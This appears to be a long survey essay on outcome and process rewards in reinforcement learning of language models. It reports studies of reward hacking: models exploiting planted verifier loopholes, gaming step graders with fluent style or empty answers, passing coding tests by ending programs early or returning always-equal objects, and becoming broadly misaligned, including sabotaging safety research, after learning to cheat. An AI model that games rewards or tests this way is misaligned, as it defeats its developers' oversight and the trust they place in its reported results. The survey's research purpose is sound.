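Both copies received outcome rewards. Neither verifier checked the reasoning, but one prevented the shortcut by testing the final answer more thoroughly. Geirhos and colleagues wanted the same remedy for Bob's exam, and adding 12/24 to the practice fractions works in the same way. The experiment is good evidence that an outcome reward can teach a shortcut and that a developer can sometimes prevent this without scoring any reasoning steps.

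A process reward might not have helped, because every line in a list of labels is true and a grader who looked only for false statements would give it full marks. The grader would have to notice that the model had answered a different question, and someone who knew to look for that could also have improved the outcome check.

The remedy depends on knowing which features are incidental. Names are easy because a program can change them without affecting anything else. It is much harder to write a program that changes only the incidental features of a legal argument or a large piece of software.

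The researchers acknowledge that they used only one kind of puzzle, trained only a 7-billion-parameter model, and couldn't see how the commercial models reasoned. They also acknowledge that their test can't show whether a model deliberately chose to list labels.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

An outcome reward causes trouble only if models reach right answers by bad methods. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in two kinds of task. In one, models solved problems from MATH. In the other, they read two responses to a request, wrote a critique, and said which was better.

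On the mathematics problems, right answers very rarely came with invalid reasoning. But when models judged pairs of responses, right verdicts often came with flawed critiques: 26.1% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model trained for judging. In one example, the responses were messages to a friend who had lost his job, and a person had preferred one because the other played down the friend's pain. A flawed critique might pick the right message but criticize something trivial.

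The researchers attribute the difference to the number of possible answers. Suppose a share $c$ of solutions have sound reasoning and are always right, while the others are right with probability $\beta$. The share of right answers that rest on flawed reasoning is then

$$\frac{(1-c)\,\beta}{c+(1-c)\,\beta}.$$

The table shows the result for $c$ = 0.6, if flawed reasoning amounts to a random guess.

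| Possible answers | Chance that a guess is right | Right answers with flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 25% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.07% |

To address this, developers often remove multiple-choice questions from mathematics training or turn them into fill-in-the-blank questions, as Wang, Wang and colleagues note. Hirshleifer's software likewise made pupils type their answers.

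But flawed reasoning is seldom a random guess, and a trick can reliably find the right answer even when many answers are possible. Crossing out the sixes in 16/64, for example, gives the correct answer, 1/4. The contrast between the two tasks may also be partly due to measurement. The researchers compared mathematical solutions with correct solutions, but counted a critique as flawed if it didn't sufficiently resemble a person's critique. A critique could therefore have been counted as flawed even if it identified a real fault that the person had missed.

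In *ContextRL*, Lu, Ma and colleagues (2026) found an intermediate rate while training a model to answer questions about images and illustrated mathematics problems. Of about 230,000 responses, 8.9% had the right answer but flawed reasoning, or roughly 15% of all the right answers. People checked 1,000 of these flawed responses and agreed that 95.8% contained errors. In one, the model correctly answered that a picture showed four horses, but it had missed one real horse and invented another behind a fence.

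Lu and colleagues then tested whether training on such solutions harms a model. They trained a model to imitate sets of its own solutions, replacing up to 30% of the sound ones with lucky ones. At 30%, its score fell from 78.6% to 77.0% on one visual mathematics test and from 63.1% to 61.3% on another, with no clear effect on a test of reading high-resolution images. The declines are small given how many solutions were replaced, but lucky methods don't spread during imitation as they do during reinforcement learning.

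### Training on steps and on answers side by side

The most direct way to compare the two rewards is to train the same model with each. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) did this with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, using GRPO on GSM8K's school word problems. It compared an ordinary outcome reward, a process reward and three mixtures of the two. The process reward was the share of the model's steps whose numbers matched those in a reference solution, with a penalty for solutions that were much too long.

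| Weight on steps | Weight on answer | Right answers | Valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 63.7% | 22% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 61.1% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.4% | Not reported |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 49.3% | Not reported |
| 0 | 1 | 53.8% | 40% |

The process reward produced ten points more correct answers than the outcome reward, but also the worst reasoning, with contradictions, repeated steps and detours. These results contradict the claim in the paper's abstract that process rewards made the steps more valid and brought solutions closer to the right length. Before training, 56% of the model's solutions had valid reasoning, so each reward used alone seems to have made the reasoning worse.

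These figures are uncertain because the researchers trained each version only once and judged reasoning on only 45 problems, so 22% and 40% are 10 and 18 solutions. The mixture with a tenth of its weight on steps did worse than either pure reward, which may be because the two signals conflict or may be due to variation between training runs. The "process" reward also partly rewarded the answer, since the last step of a reference solution normally produces it. All the test problems resembled the training problems, so the higher accuracy doesn't show that the model had learned concepts.

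In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) had much more control because they trained tiny models from scratch on problems they generated themselves. Each problem was a network of quantities linked by arithmetic and presented as a story, for example about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. The generator produced the correct steps along with each problem, so a program could check the model's steps without a trained grader.

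The models first learned from problems with 2 to 10 operations. They then had reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations and took a test with 15 to 20. The reward was

$$R = \alpha R_{\text{outcome}} + (1-\alpha) R_{\text{process}},$$

where $R_{\text{process}}$ is the share of the steps that were correct. Adding the step check improved first-attempt scores on the longer problems by 4–5%. A mixture with 80% of the weight on steps did well, and so did a strict rule that paid for a right answer only if every step was correct.

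This is a better test of learning than another set of similar problems, because the longer problems required the models to combine familiar operations in new ways. However, the test counted a solution as correct only if its steps were also correct. This favored the models rewarded for steps, and some of the 4–5% difference may come from the other models losing credit for right answers with bad steps.

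Zhang and colleagues also tested whether training carries over to problems that put the same arithmetic in a new kind of story. It did if at least 1% of the data used before reinforcement learning contained that kind of story, even in very simple problems. With 0.1% or none, reinforcement learning couldn't make up for the missing data, even though half of its problems used the new kind of story. An apparent shortcut tied to one setting may therefore come from the data the model was trained on before reinforcement learning.

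Other comparisons avoid the scoring problem by testing final answers only. Lu and colleagues trained one model with a grader that saw a full reference solution and another with a grader that saw only the final answer. The first did better on seven of eight tests, averaging 66.7% against 64.7%. Wang, Wang and colleagues rewarded a judging model for right verdicts, then added a bonus when its critique resembled a person's. The bonus raised accuracy on all seven of their tests, by 1.9 points on average. (The paper implies a larger gain, but the average it reports doesn't match its individual scores.)

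Both schemes kept the answer check and added information about the reasoning. When Wang, Wang and colleagues also gave the bonus to critiques that led to wrong verdicts, average accuracy fell by about half a point, and the model's critiques stopped improving later in training. Together with the small-model results, this suggests that adding a reliable step check to an outcome reward works better than replacing the outcome reward. The improvements are modest, though, and none of these experiments changed an incidental feature to see whether a shortcut would stop working, as the renaming test does.

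### Shortcuts that the written reasoning hides

Unlike a list of train labels, which is easy to recognise, some shortcuts leave no obvious trace in what a model writes. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* by planting loopholes in training. In one set of mathematics problems, they put the correct answer in the question, disguised as a problem number. In another, the verifier accepted any negative number. In a set of programming tasks, a program passed if it contained the word "else".

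Models learned to use the loopholes. In the first case, a model wrote a plausible solution with a mistake partway through that led to the planted answer. When the researchers planted a wrong answer instead, the model failed. In the second case, the model kept its reasoning intact and put a minus sign in front of the result.

To detect this, the researchers cut the model's reasoning off at various points and made it answer immediately. If $\hat{R}(u)$ is the average reward for answering after a fraction $u$ of the reasoning, the score is

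$$\int_0^1 \hat{R}(u)\,du .$$

A model scores near 0 if it needs all its reasoning to answer correctly, and about 0.9 if it could have done so after the first tenth. The researchers flag a solution if its score exceeds the model's average before training, on the principle that using a loophole takes less work than solving the problem.

This method detected cheating almost perfectly in a model trained on problems with disguised answers. Its F1 score, which combines the share of cheats caught with the share of alarms that were correct, was close to 1. A much larger model that read the reasoning scored about 0.7. On programming tasks, the method scored about 0.6 and the larger model scored below 0.1.

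The loopholes were artificial and most were very easy to use, so these experiments show that outcome training can teach shortcuts, but not how often it does. A model can also reach its answer early without using a loophole. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* applied a similar measure to a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 40 ordinary puzzle tasks with no planted loopholes. After outcome training, the model's answers depended less on its written reasoning in 19 of the tasks. In 17 tasks, a second model was less able to work out the answer from the reasoning alone.

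On the tasks where reasoning mattered little by the end of training, the model learned about as well when the researchers trained it to answer without reasoning. It may have found a shortcut, or it may have learned to do the task without writing anything down, as an adult can multiply 6 by 7. The researchers would have to change the puzzles to find out which. Reasoning reliably became more important only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points, presumably because those tasks were too hard to do without it.

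### When accepted errors take over

Helff and colleagues' verifier was imperfect in a particular way, since it always accepted a certain kind of bad answer. Other imperfections do much less damage. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses what happens when a verifier makes mistakes at random. If it accepts a share TPR of right answers and a share FPR of wrong ones, the average difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer is

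$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}.$$

A verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones has $J = 0.9 - 0.3 = 0.6$. Right answers still earn more on average, so training favours them, but the signal is weaker than with a perfect verifier. When $J$ is 0, the model learns nothing useful, and when $J$ is negative, training favours wrong answers.

Experiments with random errors are largely consistent with this. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors. In one, the researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, and a 7-billion-parameter model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. However, there are exceptions, such as a model that collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were reversed, even though $J$ was still 0.4.

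The average hides the danger when a verifier consistently accepts one kind of wrong answer. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models to add and subtract decimals with verifiers that had planted faults. One accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", and another any answer containing the word "python". Gupta and Joshi give the resulting accuracies:

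| Verifier | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| No errors | 85.6% |
| Always accepts "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Always accepts "python" | 0.6% |

In the "Certainly" run, the model began its solutions with that word and mostly still did the arithmetic properly. Once nearly every solution earned the reward, all the advantages were close to zero and the model stopped improving. In the "python" run, the model learned to write something that looked like a program and then make up the program's output. Training reinforced this method, which produced wrong answers, and the model lost the ability it had started with.

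A small example shows why $J$ does not predict this. Suppose a model gets 60% of sums right and uses the word "python" in one solution out of a hundred, and the verifier accepts every solution containing that word. The verifier accepts so few wrong answers at first that $J$ is about 0.99. But solutions with "python" always earn the reward, while the others earn it 60% of the time, so training makes the word more common. Egashira and colleagues' results follow this pattern, and a trigger that worked only half the time earned too little reward to become common.

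A verifier with a lower error rate can even produce a worse model. With a verifier that accepted answers slightly off in either direction, the model stopped improving at a mediocre level. When the verifier accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, and so accepted fewer wrong answers overall, performance could collapse.

Real verifiers make different kinds of errors, according to Gupta and Joshi. Programs that check mathematical answers err mostly by rejecting correct answers written in an unexpected form, which usually only slows learning. Test suites for code more often accept wrong programs. Language models used as judges tend to accept too many answers, and the models being trained can learn to exploit them. In one training run, 94% of the outputs eventually consisted only of the words "Thought Process:".

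Weak test suites may do less harm than the planted faults suggest. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied suites that accepted some wrong programs because of faults nobody had planted. It argues that such suites still distinguish correct programs from wrong ones on average, so wrong programs shouldn't become more common. The paper found that three unrelated models already wrote the same characteristic wrong programs before training, and that the leaky tests rewarded these programs. Attempts made during training also exposed leaks in 74 tasks that an earlier check had cleared.

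Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give a more general condition for when accepted errors take over. They divide a model's responses into correct ones ($G$), wrong ones that the verifier accepts ($H$), and rejected ones ($N$). For each group, $s$ is the direction in which to change the model's parameters to make that group more likely. If $q$ is the share of accepted responses that are wrong, then $q$ grows exactly when

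$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 > 0 .$$

The first term is positive if learning to give correct responses instead of rejected ones also makes accepted errors more likely relative to correct responses, and negative if it makes them relatively less likely. It might be positive if copying from the question helps produce both correct responses and accepted errors. The second term is never negative, and it increases with $q$, so errors that are already common tend to become more common. The result assumes that the verifier stays the same and never rejects a correct answer, and it describes only the direction of change at a given moment.

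In one experiment, a small language model had to replace digits in a sequence. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each question included a hint that was right about those two and wrong about the rest. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers on new questions, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers had prepared the model for this by first training it on examples that included many wrong answers that the verifier would accept.

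The training record could not have revealed the problem. Moya and colleagues prove that a developer who has only the verifier's judgments cannot tell an accepted error from a correct answer. To get more information, they checked a random quarter of the accepted answers in full. When they used the results to correct the training, 95.2% of the model's answers on new questions were correct. Like Helff and colleagues' renaming check, these audits tested the final answer, not the reasoning.

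### Newer models

Helff and colleagues tested models up to GPT-5 and OLMo-3.1, and nobody appears to have published results of the renaming test for models released since. The existing results don't clearly show whether newer models would take more shortcuts or fewer. GPT-5 produced only 4 shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles, while the smallest model in its family produced 368, which suggests that more capable models need shortcuts less. But more RLVR and more reasoning were each associated with more shortcuts, and newer models tend to have more of both.

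The closest recent evidence comes from tasks in which AI agents use software tools and a script grades the result. One study in Gupta and Joshi's review tested 13 frontier models on such tasks and found that they exploited flaws in the script between 0% and 22.3% of the time, depending on the model. A rate measured with one set of scripts is little guide to the rate with another, because a model can exploit only the flaws that a particular grader has.

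## Do process rewards teach models to reason, or to look as if they do?

A model that is rewarded for its steps can learn to reason well, but it can also learn to write steps that merely score well. The risk is smaller when a program checks the steps, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiments on generated arithmetic problems. But a process reward model's scores can depend on how a step reads as well as on whether it is right.

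### How style can earn a high score

Zheng and colleagues give a standard loss for training a PRM, where $r$ is its score for a step, between 0 and 1, and the label $y$ is 1 for a correct step and 0 for an incorrect one:

$$-y\log r-(1-y)\log(1-r).$$

The loss is small when the score is close to the label, whatever the PRM based the score on. Suppose 80% of the tidy steps in the labelled solutions are correct, but only 40% of the untidy ones. A PRM that could detect only tidiness would minimise its loss by scoring tidy steps 0.8 and untidy ones 0.4. If a developer then used those scores as a reward, the model being trained would learn to write tidily and receive 0.8 for every step, including wrong ones.

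A pupil can similarly earn marks for "showing your work" by imitating what working looks like. The pupil might write, "Both numbers have the factor 6. Cancelling it from top and bottom gives 16/64 = 1/4." This reads like a good solution, and a hurried teacher might not notice that 6 is not a factor of either number. Of the classroom experiments, Marton's is the most similar, because his students answered questions meant to produce deep reading by skimming for something to mention.

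### Three tests of step graders

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested two families of openly available PRMs, Skywork and Qwen. They first edited existing solutions and measured how much the scores changed. Rewording a solution should not change its score, but breaking its logic should lower it. The table gives the average changes for the 7-billion-parameter PRMs.

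| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make it wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Change the numbers in the question only | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Add an unfounded assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Swap in an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that PRMs detect fluency rather than verify reasoning. That is too strong for the Qwen model, which usually reacted sharply to changed numbers and unfounded assumptions. But both models often missed something obvious. In one example of a swapped question, a solution about how far Jeff walks to work appears under a question about the length of a rope, and such swaps lowered scores by only 0.2 to 0.3 on average. (The researchers describe Skywork as better at noticing these swaps, but their averages point the other way.)

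The second test was a search for strings of tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. For the smallest PRM, with 1.5 billion parameters, adding 100 tokens raised the average score from 0.24 to 0.95. The same tokens raised the scores of solutions to new problems from 0.31 to 0.92. The tokens were mostly formatting and words like "Therefore" and "Thus". But the attack had little effect on the larger Skywork model, and it lowered the scores the Qwen model gave.

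The third test is the most relevant to training. The researchers used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME problems, with a PRM's score as the only reward. With the small Skywork PRM, the average score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. With the Qwen PRM, the score reached the maximum of 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step", which the PRM didn't penalise because it contains no mistake.

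To find out how much of the Skywork gain came from style, the researchers reworded the trained model's solutions to a new set of AIME problems while keeping the mathematics the same:

| Solutions | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, then reworded | 0.472 |

Training had raised the score by 0.395, and rewording removed 0.169 of that gain, or 43%. The remaining 57% does not necessarily reflect better reasoning, since accuracy on the training problems had hardly changed.

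Rewording had barely affected scores in the first test, which used ordinary solutions. The two tests used Skywork PRMs of different sizes, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a PRM can look robust until a model trains against it. However, the model in the third test could solve almost none of the problems to begin with, so the PRM had few sound solutions to reward. A more capable model might have learned something useful from the same scores.

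### Empty answers and one long step

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* describes training runs with more capable models. The researchers wanted a PRM that needed no human labels and no reference answers. They gave a 14-billion-parameter language model a solution with a plus sign after each step up to some point and a minus sign after the next. If the model gives these signs the probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$, the score for placing the first error at step $j$ is

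$$S(j)=\log p_j^- + \sum_{t<j}\log p_t^+ .$$

They scored about 13 solutions together, so that earlier ones could serve as examples for later ones, and trained the PRM to pick the error positions that scored highest. For comparison, they trained a supervised PRM on human labels for the same collection of solutions. They then used each PRM to train Qwen2.5-7B, a general 7-billion-parameter model.

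| Source of the PRM's labels | What the model ended up writing |
|---|---|
| People | Empty or nearly empty answers, from about the 30th iteration |
| None (the unsupervised PRM) | One correct opening step, from about the 100th iteration |
| The unsupervised PRM's own judgments | The whole solution as one long step |

The third PRM learned from the unsupervised PRM's labels, but was trained by the same method as the supervised one. It did not lead to empty answers, so the researchers think the kind of gaming depends more on the labels than on the training method. Answering in one long step is the mildest of these failures, because the published example is a complete and correct solution, but it defeats the purpose of scoring steps separately.

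How the step scores are combined also matters. The training method used roughly the lowest step score as the score for the whole solution, so every additional step was another chance to lose reward. If each step is sound 90% of the time, all ten steps in a ten-step solution will be sound only about 35% of the time. Adding up the scores would instead reward padding a solution with obvious statements.

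The unsupervised PRM worked much better with two models that specialised in mathematics. Neither showed signs of gaming it, and both did better on three mathematics tests than after training with an outcome reward. The smaller model averaged 47.3% against 43.2%, and the larger one 54.3% against 52.6%. So a learned process reward can make answers more accurate, even when nothing checks the answer. The larger model collapsed within 50 iterations when it trained on the supervised PRM's scores instead.

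The researchers also added an outcome reward on a tenth of the training data, but this didn't reliably prevent gaming. Under the supervised PRM, the smaller mathematics model collapsed sooner with the outcome reward than without it. When a developer simply adds the two rewards together, an empty answer can still earn the step reward.

### Paying for good steps only when the answer is right

Multiplying the rewards closes that loophole. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE-RL*, pay for the quality of the steps only if a program has accepted the final answer:

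$$R=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the answer is wrong}\\ S_u\,\Phi\,\kappa & \text{if the answer is right.}\end{cases}$$

A language model labels each step as useful, mechanical, redundant, a reversion or an error. $S_u$ is the share of useful steps. $\Phi$ lowers the reward for the other kinds, and $\kappa$ lowers it slightly for longer solutions:

$$\Phi=\prod_k(1-\lambda_k r_k),\qquad \kappa=\frac{1}{1+\alpha\ln(N+1)}.$$

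Here $r_k$ is the share of steps with unwanted label $k$, $\lambda_k$ is the size of the penalty for that label, and $N$ is the number of steps. If every $\lambda_k$ is 0.5 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, a correct solution with six steps, all useful, earns 0.84. One that adds three redundant steps and an error earns 0.39. A wrong answer earns 0, however well it reads, and so does an empty one.

Unlike a pure outcome reward, the formula can give solutions different rewards even when every solution in a GRPO group has the right answer. Training can then favour the solutions with sounder reasoning.

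It doesn't stop shortcuts that reach the right answer, though. Crossing out the sixes passes the answer check, so the reward depends on how the judging model labels that step. Even if the judge labels it an error, the solution still gets some reward for its useful steps, and training will reinforce the solution if every other one in the group is wrong.

Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model in two stages and used this reward only in the second. In the first, they broke hard problems into sub-questions, and a program checked the answers. The model got credit for a correct sub-answer only if all the earlier ones were also correct. This stage resembles a series of outcome rewards because nobody checked the reasoning behind the sub-answers. The table shows results after training on problems from two collections.

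| Practice problems | Training | Accuracy | Useful steps | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO-Math | Outcome reward | 55.8% | 56.8% | 6,936 |
| DAPO-Math | First stage only | 65.9% | 60.7% | 6,948 |
| DAPO-Math | Both stages | 66.4% | 64.5% | 5,815 |
| Big-Math | Outcome reward | 53.6% | 59.7% | 8,228 |
| Big-Math | First stage only | 62.4% | 61.9% | 6,245 |
| Big-Math | Both stages | 64.8% | 66.5% | 5,994 |

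Most of the improvement in accuracy came from the sub-questions. Rewarding step quality added only 0.5 and 2.4 points, though it also made the solutions shorter and raised the share of useful steps. Some of the increase in useful steps was to be expected, because the evaluation used the same five labels as the reward, though with different judges and prompts. Human experts also preferred the final model's solutions to those of the outcome-trained model in 70.5% of 200 comparisons where both were correct. These comparisons measured the combined effect of both stages, so the preference can't be credited to the step reward alone.

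The details of the formula seem to matter a great deal. When the researchers removed the term for useful steps from the second stage, accuracy was 58.8%, down from 65.9% after the first stage. Accuracy was 60.9% without the penalties and 64.0% when a single overall score replaced the step labels. A slightly different step reward could therefore have made the model worse at solving problems.

Another risk is that rewarding a model for how its written reasoning looks can make that reasoning a poorer guide to what the model is doing, as Bowen Baker and colleagues warned in 2025.

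### Training judges on their reasons

Checking the answer first helps only on tasks whose answers a program can check. On other tasks, a developer has to rely on a model to judge responses, and that model may itself have learned to reach the right verdict for bad reasons.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which two models made the same choice for different reasons. A user asked for advertisements for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters and a message about playing in advance. One response left out the game's name and exceeded the limit. The other labelled its advertisements "Under 100 Characters". OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both preferred the second response, as people did. But o3 had checked the length and noticed the missing name, while o3-mini praised the label and the emoji and gave none of the four reasons the human experts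 listed.

To train judges on their reasons, the researchers split people's written explanations into separate points. A language model then matched these points one to one with the judge's reasons. The reward multiplies a score for the reasons by a score for the verdict:

$$R=R_{\text{reasons}}\times R_{\text{verdict}} .$$

$R_{\text{verdict}}$ is 1 if the judge agrees with the human preference and 0 otherwise. $R_{\text{reasons}}$ is higher when the judge finds more of the human reasons and puts them near the top of its list. If people gave four reasons and the judge found two of them, $R_{\text{reasons}}$ is 0.42 when those two come first and third on its list, and 0.16 when they come fourth and fifth.

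The researchers compared this combined reward with one for verdicts alone, using the same training procedure. Rewarding only verdicts made the judges' reasons worse. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 17.8% to 62.0%. With the combined reward, that share fell to 0.05%.

| 30-billion-parameter judge | Verdicts only | Reasons and verdicts |
|---|---|---|
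| Accuracy on RM-Bench | 84.9% | 87.1% |
| Accuracy on JudgeBench | 75.7% | 82.0% |

The accuracy figures are better evidence than the improvement in the reasons, since the judge was rewarded directly for giving reasons that matched people's. RM-Bench and JudgeBench score only verdicts, so the judge's gains there suggest it had learned to check responses more carefully. A model trained on the judge's verdicts also benefited, scoring 69.1% on a creative writing test, compared with 62.0% for a model trained by the verdict-only judge.

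But when the reward depended only on its reasons, the judge learned to give verdicts that contradicted them. Wang, Wang and colleagues had a similar problem when they gave a bonus for good critiques even if the verdict was wrong. In both cases, the reward for reasoning was useful only when the verdict was also checked.

The combined method still needs people to write down why they prefer one response to another, which is expensive. It also reproduces their oversights, since a judge gets no reward for identifying a real fault that the human experts missed.

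### From final answers to graded proofs

Mathematical proofs are harder to grade because the conclusion is usually known in advance. A model can always end with the statement it was asked to prove, so checking the last line doesn't show whether the proof is valid. DeepSeek had abandoned PRMs while developing R1, partly because of reward hacking, but it needed a way to grade the reasoning in proofs.

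Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe how the company trained a verifier to read a proof, list its faults and give it a grade. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound one with minor errors or gaps gets 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one gets 0. Mathematicians graded the first set of examples. If the human grade is $s$ and the verifier's is $s'$, the verifier earns

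$$R_{\text{score}}=1-|s'-s| .$$

This is an outcome reward for the verifier, so a verifier could earn it by correctly giving a bad proof 0 while inventing faults to justify the grade. The researchers therefore trained a second model to check whether the faults were real and justified the grade, and multiplied the verifier's reward by this model's score. The second model's average score for the quality of the verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's grades remained as accurate as before.

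The model that writes proofs also had to grade its own work. The verifier's grade for the proof had a weight of 0.76 in the model's reward, and the remaining 0.24 depended on how accurate and well founded its self-assessment was. The table shows the rewards when the self-assessment is otherwise faultless.

| Verifier's grade | Model's own grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
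| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

This training rewards a model that can't find a proof more for admitting it than for claiming a flawed proof is correct, and rewards it most for fixing the faults it finds. Before the training, the model tended to declare its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found mistakes in them.

As the proofs improved, their faults became harder to find, so the researchers ran the verifier many times on each proof and used further checks to confirm any faults it reported. A proof got full marks only if no run found a confirmed fault. This procedure replaced human grading entirely in the last two rounds. It relies on faults being easier to confirm than to find, but a faulty proof would still be marked as sound if every run missed the fault.

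Human experts graded the final model's competition proofs, so those results don't depend on the verifier being right. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. To do this, it wrote and revised many proofs for each problem, stopping when one passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds.

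These results show that training on graded reasoning can produce a very capable model without the collapse that occurred with some PRMs, but not how much of the improvement came from the grading, because the researchers did not train the same starting model on final answers for comparison. The method is also a hybrid. The grade depends on whether the steps are justified, as in a process reward, but it is a single number for the whole proof, as in an outcome reward.

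### Proofs that a computer checks

A *formal proof* removes the need for a learned grader. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines it as a proof that someone, usually with a computer, has checked exhaustively against the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Lean is a language for writing such proofs, and a small program called its kernel checks them. Let $v_t$ be 1 if step $t$ follows from the rules and what came before, and 0 otherwise. If the last step is the theorem to be proved, the reward for a proof is

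$$R=v_1\times v_2\times\dots\times v_T .$$

A reward for a finished proof that passes a checker is an outcome reward, but it also checks the process, because the proof passes only if every step does. Adding "Therefore" doesn't change the reward, and a correct opening step earns nothing unless the rest of the proof is also correct. Outcome and process rewards can still differ when every attempt fails, because only step scores give partial credit.

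The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, shows how far such checking can go. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof in 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Nobody had to read all 17 million lines. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Lean's kernel accepted all 175,187 of the proof's modules.

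A checker can have bugs, and a model could in principle exploit one instead of finding a proof. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, says that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, but that no agent appears to have exploited one in Lean without being asked to. Breitner responded by writing a checker that comes with a proof of its own correctness. The Lean and Mathlib communities ran it and several independently written checkers on the Riemann proof, so that a bug in one checker would not be enough to let a false proof through.

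Someone also has to check that the code proves the intended theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) recommends testing this whenever AI has written the code, and discusses a large collection of mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October. The post, as quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), estimates that in about 38 of the 290 cases with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. But if a training reward only required some valid proof, a model could earn it by proving something easier. For the Riemann hypothesis, the communities used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge had proved exactly the statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.

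Lean guarantees that a proof is valid, but a valid proof doesn't by itself show that what the model learned will transfer. Suppose a model crosses out the sixes in 16/64, gets 1/4 and submits the equation to Lean. The proof passes because Lean can verify the equation by ordinary arithmetic, even though the model found the answer by a trick. The same trick turns 12/24 into 1/4, which Lean would reject, just as an ordinary answer check would.

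The distinction still applies to the Riemann hypothesis, even though it is far too hard to prove by a trick like this. Testing for transfer would take new problems that need the same ideas in a different setting. The Lean and Mathlib communities expect mathematicians to help explain the new ideas in Alpöge's proof. Their explanations should make such problems easier to design.

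## Does the meaning of a reward change what is learned?

A grade can harm a pupil who feels controlled by it and help one who takes it as information. GRPO has no equivalent distinction, because it calculates advantages from the rewards alone. But the model also reads a prompt, and a developer can change how the prompt describes the task without changing the verifier. Experiments since 2025 suggest that this can change what a model learns from the same reward. Models might therefore respond to how a reward is framed even if they have no interest in the task that the reward could reduce.

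### Permission to cheat

Training on a narrow task can change how a model behaves on other tasks. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without telling the user that it was insecure, and the models began to give malicious advice and say that humans should be enslaved. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*, where "misaligned" roughly means acting against what developers and users want.

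MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, found that reward hacking can have a similar effect. They trained models on some of Anthropic's own coding tasks, which a model could pass by cheating, for instance by ending the program before any test ran or by returning an object that counted as equal to anything. The models learned about these tricks from the prompt or from earlier training on invented documents. After reinforcement learning taught them to cheat, the models also cooperated with malicious actors and sabotaged safety research in unrelated tests.

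The researchers then repeated the training with different additions to the prompt. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reproduces two of them. One told the model that its only goal was to make the grading script pass, and that this was an unusual request. The other said "Please reward hack whenever you get the opportunity", explained that this would help the developers understand their training tasks, and called hacking aligned behaviour in this case. The models still learned to cheat, but *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that this kind of permission reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75–90%. Safety training based on human preferences stopped the misbehaviour in chat but left up to 70% of it in some tests where the model acted as an agent.

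Models earned the same reward for the same tricks whether or not they were told the tricks were allowed, so the reward can't explain the difference in what they learned.

Jose and Stastny found the same effect in an open 70-billion-parameter model. They trained it with GRPO on 103 programming problems whose tests they had deliberately made wrong. By the end of training, models that had learned to cheat did so nearly every time. The researchers then scored the models on ten measures of misconduct. In one scenario, a trading assistant learns that its firm will expand the AI's role if one more human manager is found to have broken the rules, and it can fabricate the evidence. Models that had learned to cheat without permission became clearly more misaligned, while those trained with permission scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

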